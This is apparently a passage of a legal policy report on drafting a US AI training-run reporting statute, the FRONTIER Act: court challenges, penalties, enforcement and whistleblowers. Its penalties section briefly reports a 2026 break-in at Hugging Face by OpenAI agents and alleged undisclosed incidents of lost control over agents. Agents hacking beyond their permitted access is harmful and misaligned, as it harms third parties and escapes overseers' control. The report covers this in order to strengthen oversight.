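From 1984 to 2024, unclear wording usually helped the agency. Under *Chevron* deference, courts assumed that Congress had left any ambiguity for the agency to resolve, and they accepted its reading if it was reasonable. *The Administrative State* (2025), a paper by the law firm Stevens & Lee, explains that the Supreme Court abandoned this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, an agency had required herring boats to pay up to about $700 a day for the observers they carried. The statute let the government put observers on fishing boats and made certain other fleets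 pay for them, but it didn't mention herring boats. Lower courts had sided with the agency, but the Supreme Court told them to work out the statute's meaning themselves.

*Loper Bright* still lets Congress give an agency discretion, as long as Congress does so expressly. A judge then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of the grant and gave sensible reasons for its decisions. One of the Court's examples was a reporting law that requires companies in the nuclear industry to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". Without the phrase beginning "as defined by", a judge would decide what counts as a substantial safety hazard.

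An express grant can let an agency set a numerical threshold. Federal law exempts executives and professionals from overtime pay and lets the Labor Department "define and delimit" those terms. In September 2024, a federal appeals court upheld a rule that the exemption generally doesn't cover anyone earning less than $684 a week. Two months later, a district judge in Texas threw out a new rule raising the figure to $1,128. The judge reasoned that Congress had made the exemption depend on the work people do, and that such a high salary test would largely replace that criterion. A compute threshold is less open to this objection, because Congress itself would have chosen the number of operations as the test.

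The FRONTIER Act has fewer express grants of rulemaking power than it needs. It requires the Under Secretary to set criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", which clearly lets the agency define that term. But it has no general clause allowing rules to carry out the Act. The Under Secretary therefore has no clear power to define "loss of control", one of the incidents that developers must report within 72 hours, or to decide how broad a "broad data set" has to be before the bill covers a model trained on it. The agency could publish its opinion on both terms, but a judge would not have to follow it.

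### Why the power should mention AI training

An agency can also lose in court when the law's wording seems broad enough to support its rule. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any agency power of great economic or political significance. In 2022, for example, the Supreme Court refused to read a workplace safety law as permission for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

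The latest big case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports, among other things, in response to a foreign threat. Trump had relied on that word to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from every trading partner. The Court held, 6–3, that the act doesn't authorize tariffs. The act's list of powers has nine verbs but doesn't mention taxes or duties, and no president had used it for tariffs in half a century. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and sets limits, such as one law's cap of 15 percent for 150 days.

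Only three of the six justices in the majority, John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case. A drafter can satisfy both groups by naming the power and stating its limits.

Requiring reports from about 15 companies is a much smaller step than imposing tariffs, so a court might well have upheld BIS's 2024 rule. But the Defense Production Act doesn't mention AI, and each AI reporting bill that fails in Congress gives challengers more evidence against the agency. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court noted that Congress had repeatedly rejected the kind of program the EPA was trying to create.

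The tariff ruling is less of a threat to the cloud provisions in Biden's 2023 order, although they relied on the same emergency act. That act separately lets the president require reports on the transactions it covers, which must involve property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A president could use the act to ask a cloud company about its foreign customers, but probably not to ask an American laboratory about a training run on its own chips.

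General powers can also be too blunt. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock doubts that the powers were legally sound, and notes that they weren't designed for frontier AI and that the company got no due process. A law passed by Congress for such cases would have given the government a narrower tool and Anthropic a way to respond.

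### How much guidance Congress has to give

A challenger could next argue that Congress gave away too much power, even if it did so clearly. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that lets an agency make rules must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Challenges under this requirement, known as the nondelegation doctrine, almost never succeed. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) counts only two times the Supreme Court has struck down a statute on this ground, both in 1935. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), the Court has accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest" and setting "just and reasonable" rates.

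The most recent attempt failed at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress should have set a fixed rate or a dollar cap. The Court, again 6–3, found enough guidance in the statute, which requires payments to be "sufficient" to support the program and describes whom to help and with which services. The word "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum, because the FCC must raise enough for the program but no more than it needs. The Court also accepted that a private company calculates the figures, since the FCC has the final say.

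That last point helps the FRONTIER Act, which relies on government-licensed private assessors. They decide how often to report beyond the six-month minimum and which fixes to recommend. Courts would probably uphold this role as long as the fixes are only recommendations and the government can revoke the licenses.

Commentators disagree about whether the nondelegation doctrine still matters. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment suggests that the Supreme Court is losing interest in it, because the end of *Chevron* deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine already address most worries about broad delegation. Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* notes that no precedent stops the Court from striking down a statute for violating the doctrine.

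The threshold clause in the sample statute needs a small change in either case. Subsection (i) lets the Secretary choose any number from 10^24 to 10^27 but includes no criteria for choosing. The range might be enough by itself, but one added sentence stating the threshold's purpose would guide the choice and give a court a standard for reviewing the Secretary's reasons.

### Required reports and the Fourth Amendment

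The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and companies have argued that the ban covers compulsory reports. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded reports on their compliance. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and set a lenient test: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't have to suspect anyone of wrongdoing. In 1974, the Court relied on the same test when it upheld a requirement that banks report large cash transactions.

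A training-run report with a short list of contents would easily hold up in court. The list of cloud customers in the cluster report is a little more open to challenge. In 2019, a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over monthly data on all its listings, largely because the demand was so sweeping. The cluster report covers only the identities of customers who rented enough capacity for 10^26 operations. An agency that extended it to every customer, or to what customers were computing, would risk a similar ruling.

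The statute should also let a company ask a judge to narrow a follow-up question before penalties begin. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand, because the owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. Companies should not have this option for the basic report, because any of them could then delay filing by going to court.

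### Confidential reports, publication and the First Amendment

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak, and whether a reporting rule is constitutional can depend on who will read the reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim because only the agency would read the filings and the government routinely requires many like them. The court declined to decide whether the SEC could publish the holdings, because the SEC had not yet tried to.

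Three years later, the same court struck down part of an SEC rule on minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That part required some companies to state publicly that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court thought this made the companies confess to having blood on their hands, which went well beyond reporting a fact.

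A court may find a reporting requirement unconstitutional even if the reports stay confidential. A 2022 California law required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessments to the state attorney general on request. The state had to keep them secret, but a federal appeals court still found the requirement probably unconstitutional in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), because it forced companies to form and express opinions about which content harms children.

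A drafter should therefore ask for facts the company has, such as dates, addresses, operation counts and test results, and not for its opinion of how dangerous its model is. The sample statute does this.

The FRONTIER Act takes more legal risk by requiring developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk with each new model. A developer could argue that this compels it to state an opinion on a disputed subject. The government would reply that developers choose their own methods and have to publish only assessments they have carried out, with trade secrets removed. That reply is reasonable, but courts are still more likely to strike down the publication duties than the bill's confidential incident reporting. Since publication doesn't depend on the agency, a statute may reasonably include both as long as the confidential duties don't depend on the public ones.

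### Weak and strong wording for three powers

The table sets a clause of the kind often found in bills beside a version written to survive these challenges.

| Power | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| Defining terms | The Secretary may issue such rules as are necessary to carry out this section. | The terms "one model", "affiliate", "networked" and "rented" have the meanings the Secretary gives them by regulation. No regulation may exclude a run or cluster that the ordinary meaning of this section covers. |
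| Adding report contents | A report shall include such other information as the Secretary considers appropriate. | The Secretary may by regulation add to a report any fact about the size, timing, location, ownership, testing or security of a run, model or cluster that the person has or can obtain at reasonable cost. The Secretary may not require an opinion or publish a report. |
| Changing the threshold | The Secretary may adjust the threshold as appropriate. | The Secretary may by regulation replace the general threshold with the number from 10^24 to 10^27 that the Secretary finds will best cover the training of models able to help cause mass casualties, considering gains in training efficiency and the number of reports. |

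The weak clause on definitions lets the agency fill in details, but a court would probably still decide for itself what "one model" means. Its decision could matter if a company trained two halves of a system separately, each below the threshold, then joined them and claimed that it had trained two models. The strong clause names the terms that companies are most likely to dispute and makes the Secretary's definitions of them binding. Its second sentence guards against a Secretary hostile to the law, who could otherwise define "networked" so narrowly that no cluster qualified.

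The weak clause on contents gives the Secretary plenty of discretion, since courts have treated "appropriate" as flexible, but it doesn't say what the questions must be about. A company could call the demand too indefinite under *Morton Salt*, or claim that the Secretary was using a report on training runs to ask about something else, such as its pricing. The strong clause addresses both objections by listing the subjects. The words "by regulation" mean that companies get notice and a chance to comment before the Secretary adds to the form. The limit to facts addresses the California ruling, and the ban on publication keeps the reports in the safer First Amendment category. The Secretary could still publish totals, such as the number of runs reported in a year.

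The word "adjust" is risky in the threshold clause because a court could read it as allowing only modest changes, and a tenfold cut is not obviously modest. The strong clause says "replace" and gives the range, which should prevent the argument that 10^25 is too large a step down from 10^26. It also requires a finding about mass casualties, which supplies the missing purpose. The strong clause would become the first sentence of subsection (i)(2), and the limits that follow it, a 180-day delay and a three-year expiry, would stay.

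The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary add to the required contents of some documents but not others. Incident reports must include any additional information that the Under Secretary requires by regulation, and a similar clause covers the reports that very large developers file after an outside assessment. For the registration statement, the bill lists the contents and lets the Under Secretary prescribe only the "form and manner". Courts usually assume that Congress meant something by including words in one provision and omitting them from another, so an Under Secretary who tried to turn registration into a training-run report, by adding a line for planned runs, would probably lose in court.

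### Proofreading the FRONTIER Act

An express grant of rulemaking power depends on correct cross-references. The FRONTIER Act mistakenly cites numbered definitions by letter, which affects the definition of a frontier developer and the powers to set criteria for modifications and to change thresholds. In each case, the letter's place in the alphabet matches the number of the correct definition.

A court can correct an obvious drafting error if only one correction makes sense. In 1993, the Supreme Court held that misplaced quotation marks in a 1916 act had not repealed a banking law, since Congress's meaning was clear from the rest of the act. The government would probably win the same argument here, though a developer could use the error to delay its first penalty case.

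Other mistakes in the bill are harder to correct, because the literal words make sense:

- When the Under Secretary changes a threshold, the bill requires attention to the effect on companies subject to "sections 5 and 6". The reporting duties are in sections 4 and 5. Section 6 only makes the larger developers follow the rules for smaller ones as well, so the literal reading leaves out the lowest tier.
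- The list of violations that can cost a very large developer $1 million a day includes section 5(k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and gives developers nothing to violate. It omits section 5(l), which requires developers to keep their assessment records for five years. Someone probably inserted a subsection and forgot to update the list. Courts read penalties narrowly, so a developer that shredded its records might pay nothing. The Attorney General could seek an injunction, but that is little use once the records are gone.
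- An affiliate is a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". The usual legal definition covers direct control too. Read literally, a subsidiary that its parent owns directly isn't an affiliate, so a rich parent's revenue might not count toward its laboratory's tier.
- A frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone has made available or used in commerce. A model still in training meets neither condition. A court would probably stretch the definition so that the words about starting to train had some effect.

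The agency could not fix the affiliate definition by regulation, because the bill gives it no power to define that term. If Congress enacted the bill with these mistakes, it would have to pass another law to be sure of fixing them.

Referring to definitions by name avoids much of the problem. "The number of operations in the definition of 'frontier model'" still works after a committee renumbers the section, but "subsection (l)" may not. The sample statute cites its own subsections by letter, so those cross-references would need the same check after every amendment.

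### Findings and the power over commerce

Many statutes open with findings, which are statements of fact explaining why Congress acted, but the FRONTIER Act has none. Findings can show a court why training dates are relevant to national security, what public interest justifies compelled speech, and that Congress deliberately chose to regulate AI training. Three or four sentences are enough to say that models above the threshold may help people build weapons, that thieves target the models' weights, and that the government can't ask about security during a run it doesn't know about.

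Congress's findings don't create duties or widen an agency's powers, and courts don't have to accept them. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down part of the Violence Against Women Act although Congress had collected extensive evidence that gender-motivated violence harmed the economy. The Court thought the violence itself wasn't commercial activity.

Training runs are a much easier case, because companies buy or rent chips across state lines to build products they sell nationally. The statute should still tie its duties to commerce in the operative text. The FRONTIER Act does this in its definitions, but the sample definition of a covered training run doesn't. It should include the words "in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce", which courts read as using Congress's full power over commerce.

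### Which court hears challenges, and by when

If the statute doesn't name a court, a company can usually challenge a regulation in the federal district court where it is based, and has six years to do so. Under *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), the six years start when the rule first harms that company. A truck stop that opened in 2018 could therefore sue over a 2011 rule on debit card fees. Because so many new AI companies are starting up, an AI reporting rule might never be safe from challenge.

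The choice of court can decide the outcome. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and Atlanta upheld the telephone subsidy fund before the one in New Orleans struck it down, and the Supreme Court had to settle the matter. The FRONTIER Act names a court, the federal district court in Washington, only for emergency orders. Challenges to its rules on safety frameworks and assessors would fall under the default rules on where to sue.

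The Clean Air Act is a better model. It requires challenges to national rules to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and it bars companies from raising the same objections later as a defense. A reporting law has to state that bar explicitly, because in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) the Supreme Court held that a deadline for direct challenges doesn't by itself stop a defendant from disputing an agency's reading of the law in an enforcement case.

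The deadline has two drawbacks. A judge may think it unfair to hold a company to a deadline that passed before the company existed, so the sample text below allows a late suit on grounds that arise after the deadline. The deadline also protects bad rules. If a hostile Secretary issued a rule weakening the reports, its opponents would have only 60 days to sue, and they might struggle to show that the rule had harmed them. In that situation, the limits in the strong clauses matter more than the deadline.

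### Severability

A severability clause provides that if a court strikes down one part of a law, the rest stays in force. The introduced FRONTIER Act doesn't have one, but courts normally remove only the invalid part anyway. In 2010, for example, the Supreme Court struck down the protection from removal that Congress had given members of an accounting oversight board, but let the board keep operating even though the law had no severability clause.

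A clause is still worth including if it specifies what applies once the invalid part is gone, because courts will remove words but are reluctant to write new ones. For example, if a judge threw out a regulation that had replaced the 10^26 threshold, the clause could restore the statute's own number, so companies would know at once which threshold applied.

Some provisions should fall if a court strikes down a related one. The FRONTIER Act offers federal duties in exchange for displacing state laws on the same subjects. If a court struck down the federal publication duty on First Amendment grounds and left the rest, states still couldn't enforce their own disclosure laws, so none would be in force. An inseverability clause, which makes one provision fall with another, could tie each limit on the states to the federal duty offered in exchange.

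The following text would go after the threshold clause. The strong clauses on definitions and contents would become paragraphs (1) and (2) of subsection (j).

> (j)(3) QUESTIONS. The Secretary may send written questions about the subjects listed in paragraph (2) to a person responsible for a covered training run or covered cluster. The person shall answer within 30 days, or within 10 days ask a United States district court to narrow or set aside the questions. No penalty accrues for leaving a question unanswered while the court considers a timely request.
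>
> (k) REVIEW. (1) A person may challenge a regulation under this section only in the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The person must file the challenge within 60 days after the regulation is published or, if the grounds for the challenge arise later, within 60 days after they arise.
>
> (2) No court may review the validity of a regulation in a proceeding to enforce this section.
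>
> (3) Filing a challenge does not suspend a regulation or any duty under this section.
>
> (l) SEVERABILITY. If a court holds any part of this section or of a regulation under it invalid, the rest remains in force. If the court sets aside a regulation, the definitions, contents and threshold stated in this section apply in its place.

Paragraph (j)(3) lets the Secretary question companies even if the Defense Production Act lapses. The power covers only the listed subjects, so a company asked about its prices can object that they aren't on the list. Under subsection (l), a company that defeats a regulation must still file the basic report, and may face a lower threshold than the one it challenged.

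## Penalties and who can enforce them

The sample statute specifies what companies must report and when, but a company that ignored it would face no consequence. To enforce a reporting duty, the government needs a clear definition of the violation, a way to detect it, a penalty larger than what the company gains by not reporting, and an official able and willing to sue.

Because of a gap in its definitions, California's SB 53 didn't cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires a company to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack injured nobody. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

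California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the unfair competition law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities in the suit would owe $400,000 between them. Bonta can argue for a higher count, such as one violation per misled customer, and also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered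 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

If state law had required a report on each incident, Bonta could have sued over the missing reports without having to prove that OpenAI deceived anyone. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to such a requirement, because it makes any loss of control over a frontier model reportable, even if it causes no injury.

### Maximum penalties

| Law or bill | Violation | Maximum penalty | Who can enforce it |
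|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Willfully refusing to answer a BIS survey | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Justice Department, by prosecution |
| FRONTIER Act | Breach of a reporting or publication duty | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general; state attorneys general who have opted in |
| FRONTIER Act | Operating without registration | $10,000 a day | Same |
| FRONTIER Act | Defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day; if willful, also a $1 million fine and ten years in prison | US attorney general |
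| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or report, making false statements, or breaking the company's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | California attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Breach of a developer's duties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | New York attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Breach of a general-purpose model developer's duties | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

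The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the 2024 survey, sets a maximum fine of $10,000. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that would rent 100,000 H100 chips for three minutes. General criminal law raises the maximum for a company to $200,000, enough for an hour. Prison is a more serious threat, but prosecutors would have to prove that someone willfully refused to comply.

The FRONTIER Act's $10,000 registration penalty is fixed, so a judge couldn't raise it for a company that hid on purpose or lower it for one that missed a renewal by a day. In the House text, it also overlaps with the $1 million penalty for any violation of section 4, which contains the registration duty. Read literally, the text could make an unregistered developer owe both. A court would probably apply only the $10,000 penalty, because courts usually let a specific provision override a general one.

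The bill doesn't explain how to count violations either. If an incident report omits three required facts, a developer might owe up to $1 million or up to $3 million a day. The Supreme Court settled a similar question in *Bittner v. United States* (2023), about a man who filed his reports on foreign bank accounts late for five years. The government counted 272 accounts at $10,000 each and demanded $2.72 million. The Court counted five reports and cut the penalty to $50,000.

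### What a breach would cost a developer

The table below shows the maximum cost of a 90-day violation of the FRONTIER Act, as a share of the minimum 36-month AI spending required for each of the two higher tiers.

| Ninety days of | Maximum penalty | Share of $1 billion | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating without registration | $900,000 | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| One reporting breach | $90 million | 9% | 0.9% |
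| Defying an emergency order | $900 million | 90% | 9% |

A company that spends $1 billion over 36 months spends about $913,000 a day, so a penalty of $1 million a day would roughly double its costs. For a company that spends $10 billion over the same period, the penalty would add 11 percent. The registration penalty would add about 1 percent for the smaller company and 0.1 percent for the larger one. Because registering is easy, that may still be enough to make a forgetful company file, but it wouldn't stop a company that had a reason to hide.

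For training runs, the main reason to break the reporting rule is likely to be avoiding delay. Suppose a developer has rented 100,000 H100 chips for a 35-day run of 10^26 operations. On the planned start day, it discovers that it never filed the opening report, which was due 30 days earlier. If it files that day and waits 30 days, the idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, for a total of $144 million. If it files and starts at once, its report is 30 days late, and at $1 million a day it owes at most $30 million. Even if the developer recovered three-quarters of the chips' cost by using them for other work during the wait, waiting would cost $36 million, which is still more than the maximum penalty.

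The company would also consider its chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in five, a $30 million penalty has an expected cost of only $6 million. Judges often impose less than the maximum.

A company can gain far more by hiding an incident than by starting early. If it is about to sell shares at a valuation of $500 billion, and news of a reported incident would lower that valuation by 1 percent, its owners would lose $5 billion. The penalty for failing to report the incident for 90 days would be at most $90 million.

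A flat maximum is also hardest on small companies. For a laboratory with $20 million in yearly revenue, $90 million is four and a half years' revenue. The EU's maximum for large companies is a percentage of revenue. Three percent of $20 billion is $600 million, enough to matter to a large developer. Small companies, however, still face a flat maximum under the EU's alternative limit of €15 million.

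The cost of the run is a better basis for the penalty when a company fails to report a training run. A maximum of twice the market cost of the computing would be about $336 million for the run in the example, and it would rise as runs got bigger. Congress should limit this penalty to companies that knew they had to report, partly because the Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without filing the required report. The Supreme Court refused to let the government keep all of it, since the money was lawful and the government had lost only information. An AI company would make the same argument, and the findings suggested earlier would help the government answer it.

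### Agency fines and lawsuits

Federal agencies used to impose many fines themselves, after a hearing before an in-house judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court restricted this. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, and his firm $300,000 for misleading investors. The Court held, 6–3, that the Seventh Amendment gave them the right to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish and securities fraud closely resembles the fraud that courts have tried for centuries.

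Failing to file a training-run report doesn't resemble any traditional common-law claim. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers without a jury trial for breaking workplace safety rules, because Congress had created those duties. *Jarkesy* distinguished that decision without overruling it, so Commerce could argue that its own fines were valid too. But the *Jarkesy* majority relied heavily on the fact that the penalty was money meant to punish, and a fine for not reporting would be the same kind of penalty. A company would therefore have a good enough argument to delay the first case for years.

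On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the Federal Communications Commission in *FCC v. AT&T*, resolving a split between two appeals courts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026). The commission had imposed more than $100 million in penalties on AT&T and Verizon over access to customers' location data (Roll Call, 2026). The companies went to appeals courts rather than wait for the Justice Department to sue for the money. One court threw out AT&T's penalty, and another upheld Verizon's.

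The FCC won in the Supreme Court because its penalty orders have little legal effect. Under the statute, a company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and a jury considers the case afresh. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) describes the orders as statements of the agency's views. Clarence Thomas dissented because the companies had paid in the honest belief that they had to, and the orders had said that payment "shall be" made, as Mayer Brown (2026) notes. A new statute can avoid his objection by requiring each order to state that no payment is due before a judgment.

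Congress could let Commerce investigate a missing report, publish a finding and propose a penalty, provided that the company can have a jury make the final decision. Some companies would pay to end the matter, and investors would notice the finding. If a company refuses to pay, collection depends on the Justice Department. The FCC relies on the department in the same way. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the government had collected $6,790 of the $208 million in fines the FCC had imposed on robocallers over several years.

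Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general sues in federal court for all penalties, with no agency stage first. This avoids the *Jarkesy* problem. A jury decides whether the company broke the law, and the judge sets the penalty. Lawsuits are slow when the facts are complicated, as in fraud cases, but whether a company filed a report on time is a simple question. If nobody disputes the facts, a judge can rule without a trial.

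Suing directly is the better choice for a short reporting law, with one provision borrowed from the Federal Trade Commission Act. When the FTC wants a civil penalty, it must first notify the Justice Department, which has 45 days to take the case. If the department doesn't, the FTC can sue in its own name. Giving the Commerce Secretary the same option would help if the Justice Department were too busy to sue, but not if the White House didn't want a case, because the president controls both departments.

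### State attorneys general

State attorneys general are mostly elected, and no president can fire them. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot when Bonta filed his suit, according to Boone. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI. Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined them, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

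Congress has let states enforce federal law before. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, for example, a state attorney general can sue a website in federal court after notifying the FTC. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets a state attorney general who has opted in sue for the same penalties and court orders as the US attorney general, except over emergency orders. This power matters more because the bill also displaces many of the states' own laws on the same subjects.

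The opt-in is a weak point in the U.S. House of Representatives text. States opt in "pursuant to the regulations promulgated by the Under Secretary", but another section says only that the Under Secretary "may" write those regulations. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in and that none could sue. A state might try to opt in by letter, but a judge might not accept it. States should be able to enforce the law without the agency's help when the agency fails to act.

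Once the US attorney general sues a developer, no state may sue it over the same violation while the federal case is pending. If a state sued first, the court must stay, or pause, the state's case on the violations in the federal complaint.

An administration friendly to a developer could end any state case against it by filing a federal case and settling for a small penalty. For example, Texas might sue a developer over a 90-day reporting breach and ask for $90 million. The Justice Department could then file its own case, which would stay the Texas suit. If the department settled six months later for $100,000 and the judge entered the settlement as a final judgment, the stay would not lift early, because the bill allows that only if the court dismisses the federal case "without a binding resolution on the merits". Texas could try to resume its suit after the final judgment, but the developer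 would argue that the government had already collected the penalty for that violation. The developer would probably win, since Texas was suing for the same federal penalty.

Some federal control over state suits would help keep a developer from paying twice for one violation or facing conflicting orders from several judges on how to fix it. It would also help against a constitutional challenge based on *Printz v. United States* (1997), in which the Supreme Court warned that Congress would weaken the presidency if it could hand the execution of federal laws to state officers. Courts haven't used that reasoning to strike down state suits under federal law, but a developer could try it, and a federal right to join the case is a useful answer. The FRONTIER Act already requires states to give notice and lets the US attorney general intervene. Its stay goes further than the 1998 privacy law, which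 bars new state suits during a federal one but doesn't stop suits that states have already begun.

The bar on new suits has a drafting error. For the reporting duties in section 4, it applies when the US attorney general sues "under subparagraph (A)", but subparagraph (A) covers suits by states. The parallel text in section 5 cites the right provision, so a court would probably correct the mistake. The bar and the stay also apply only to suits under section 4's general penalty provision. The $10,000 registration penalty is in a separate provision, so nothing in the bill stops a state from suing an unregistered developer at the same time as the Justice Department.

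If states can enforce the law, it should also specify what information they receive. Under the FRONTIER Act, states that opt in receive confidential incident reports. Sending training-run reports to 50 more offices would increase the risk of theft, and states don't need to see the contents to notice that a report is missing. A yearly list of which companies filed would let a state ask why the developer of a well-known new model wasn't on it.

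### Finding violations

According to Boone, Bonta wrote in his complaint against OpenAI that the extent of its legal violations was unknown because the company was not transparent. His office had started a formal investigation and, on September 30, about seven weeks before the state sued, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes the subpoena as part of an investigation into incidents resulting from the company's operations and models.

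The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce no subpoena power. The Under Secretary can ask a developer for its audit report and, at the highest tier, for the full outside assessment and the material behind it. Neither request would reveal a company that had filed nothing. Once the attorney general sues, the government can demand documents under the normal rules of litigation, but it needs some evidence before it can sue. The sample statute's power to send written questions is better, but it should also cover documents.

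The bill's yearly audit checks whether a large developer followed its own published safety framework, but the auditor doesn't have to check operation counts or look for missing incident reports. The lowest tier has no audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. Congress could cheaply require the auditor to compare the developer's chip logs with the reports it filed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, similarly argues that California must strengthen its capacity to check companies' claims and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

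The customer lists in cluster reports would let the government check for missing training-run reports. Suppose cloud companies name 60 customers that rented enough capacity for a run of 10^26 operations, and 25 of them have filed training-run reports. The agency would send questions to the other 35 and give each 30 days to answer. Most would reply that they were running finished models. A customer that knowingly and willfully lied would be committing the crime of making a false statement to a federal agency. This method wouldn't catch a developer that trained in its own data center and filed no cluster report. Power companies would notice the electricity use, but they wouldn't know what the chips were doing.

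Employees of such a developer would know about the run. The FRONTIER Act's incident channel is open to "a member of the public", so an engineer could use it. But the introduced bill has no whistleblower protection to stop the company from firing the engineer or suing over a confidentiality agreement. Companies have used such agreements to keep people quiet. In 2024, OpenAI released former employees from exit terms that threatened their vested shares if they criticized the company. Federal trade secret law already protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to the government, but it doesn't protect their jobs.

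SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training runs might not qualify. A bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover AI workers more broadly and offer reinstatement and double back pay.

Congress also has to specify which complaints the law protects. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a manager lost his job after complaining to senior managers about possible securities violations. The Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation provision of the 2010 financial reform law didn't protect him because he hadn't gone to the SEC. Most employees raise a problem inside the company first, so a law that protects only outside complaints would leave them unprotected when they do. Under the same financial law, people whose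 information leads to large SEC penalties receive 10 to 30 percent of the money. A similar reward makes sense for reports about training runs, since a specialist who reports an employer may have trouble finding another job in such a small industry.

### Honest mistakes and candor

Severe penalties can make companies less open. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred. A company that faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day after that deadline has a reason to investigate slowly and involve its lawyers throughout. Larger penalties discourage companies from hiding clear violations, but they also discourage them from finding out whether a suspected violation happened.

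The 2022 cyber incident act, at the other extreme, sets no fine for failing to report. If CISA thinks a company has hidden an incident, it can request information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Justice Department to enforce the subpoena in court. That process suits crime victims, whose cooperation CISA needs, but a developer that skips a training-run report isn't a victim. A subpoena sent after the run ends also comes too late to protect the model's weights during training.

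The FRONTIER Act protects honest mistakes unevenly. A developer breaks the rule against false statements in its public model reports only if it knows that a statement is inaccurate, and it also has a defense if it acted reasonably and in good faith. The registration statement has no such defense, so a wrong office address could cost $10,000 a day. It would be more sensible to reverse this. A developer can check an address before filing, but the harder a fact is to check, the more room the law should leave for error. Operation counts are in between in difficulty. Two competent engineers could reasonably put the same run on opposite sides of the threshold, and the law shouldn't penalize a company for choosing the lower figure if it kept complete records and corrected the figure promptly.

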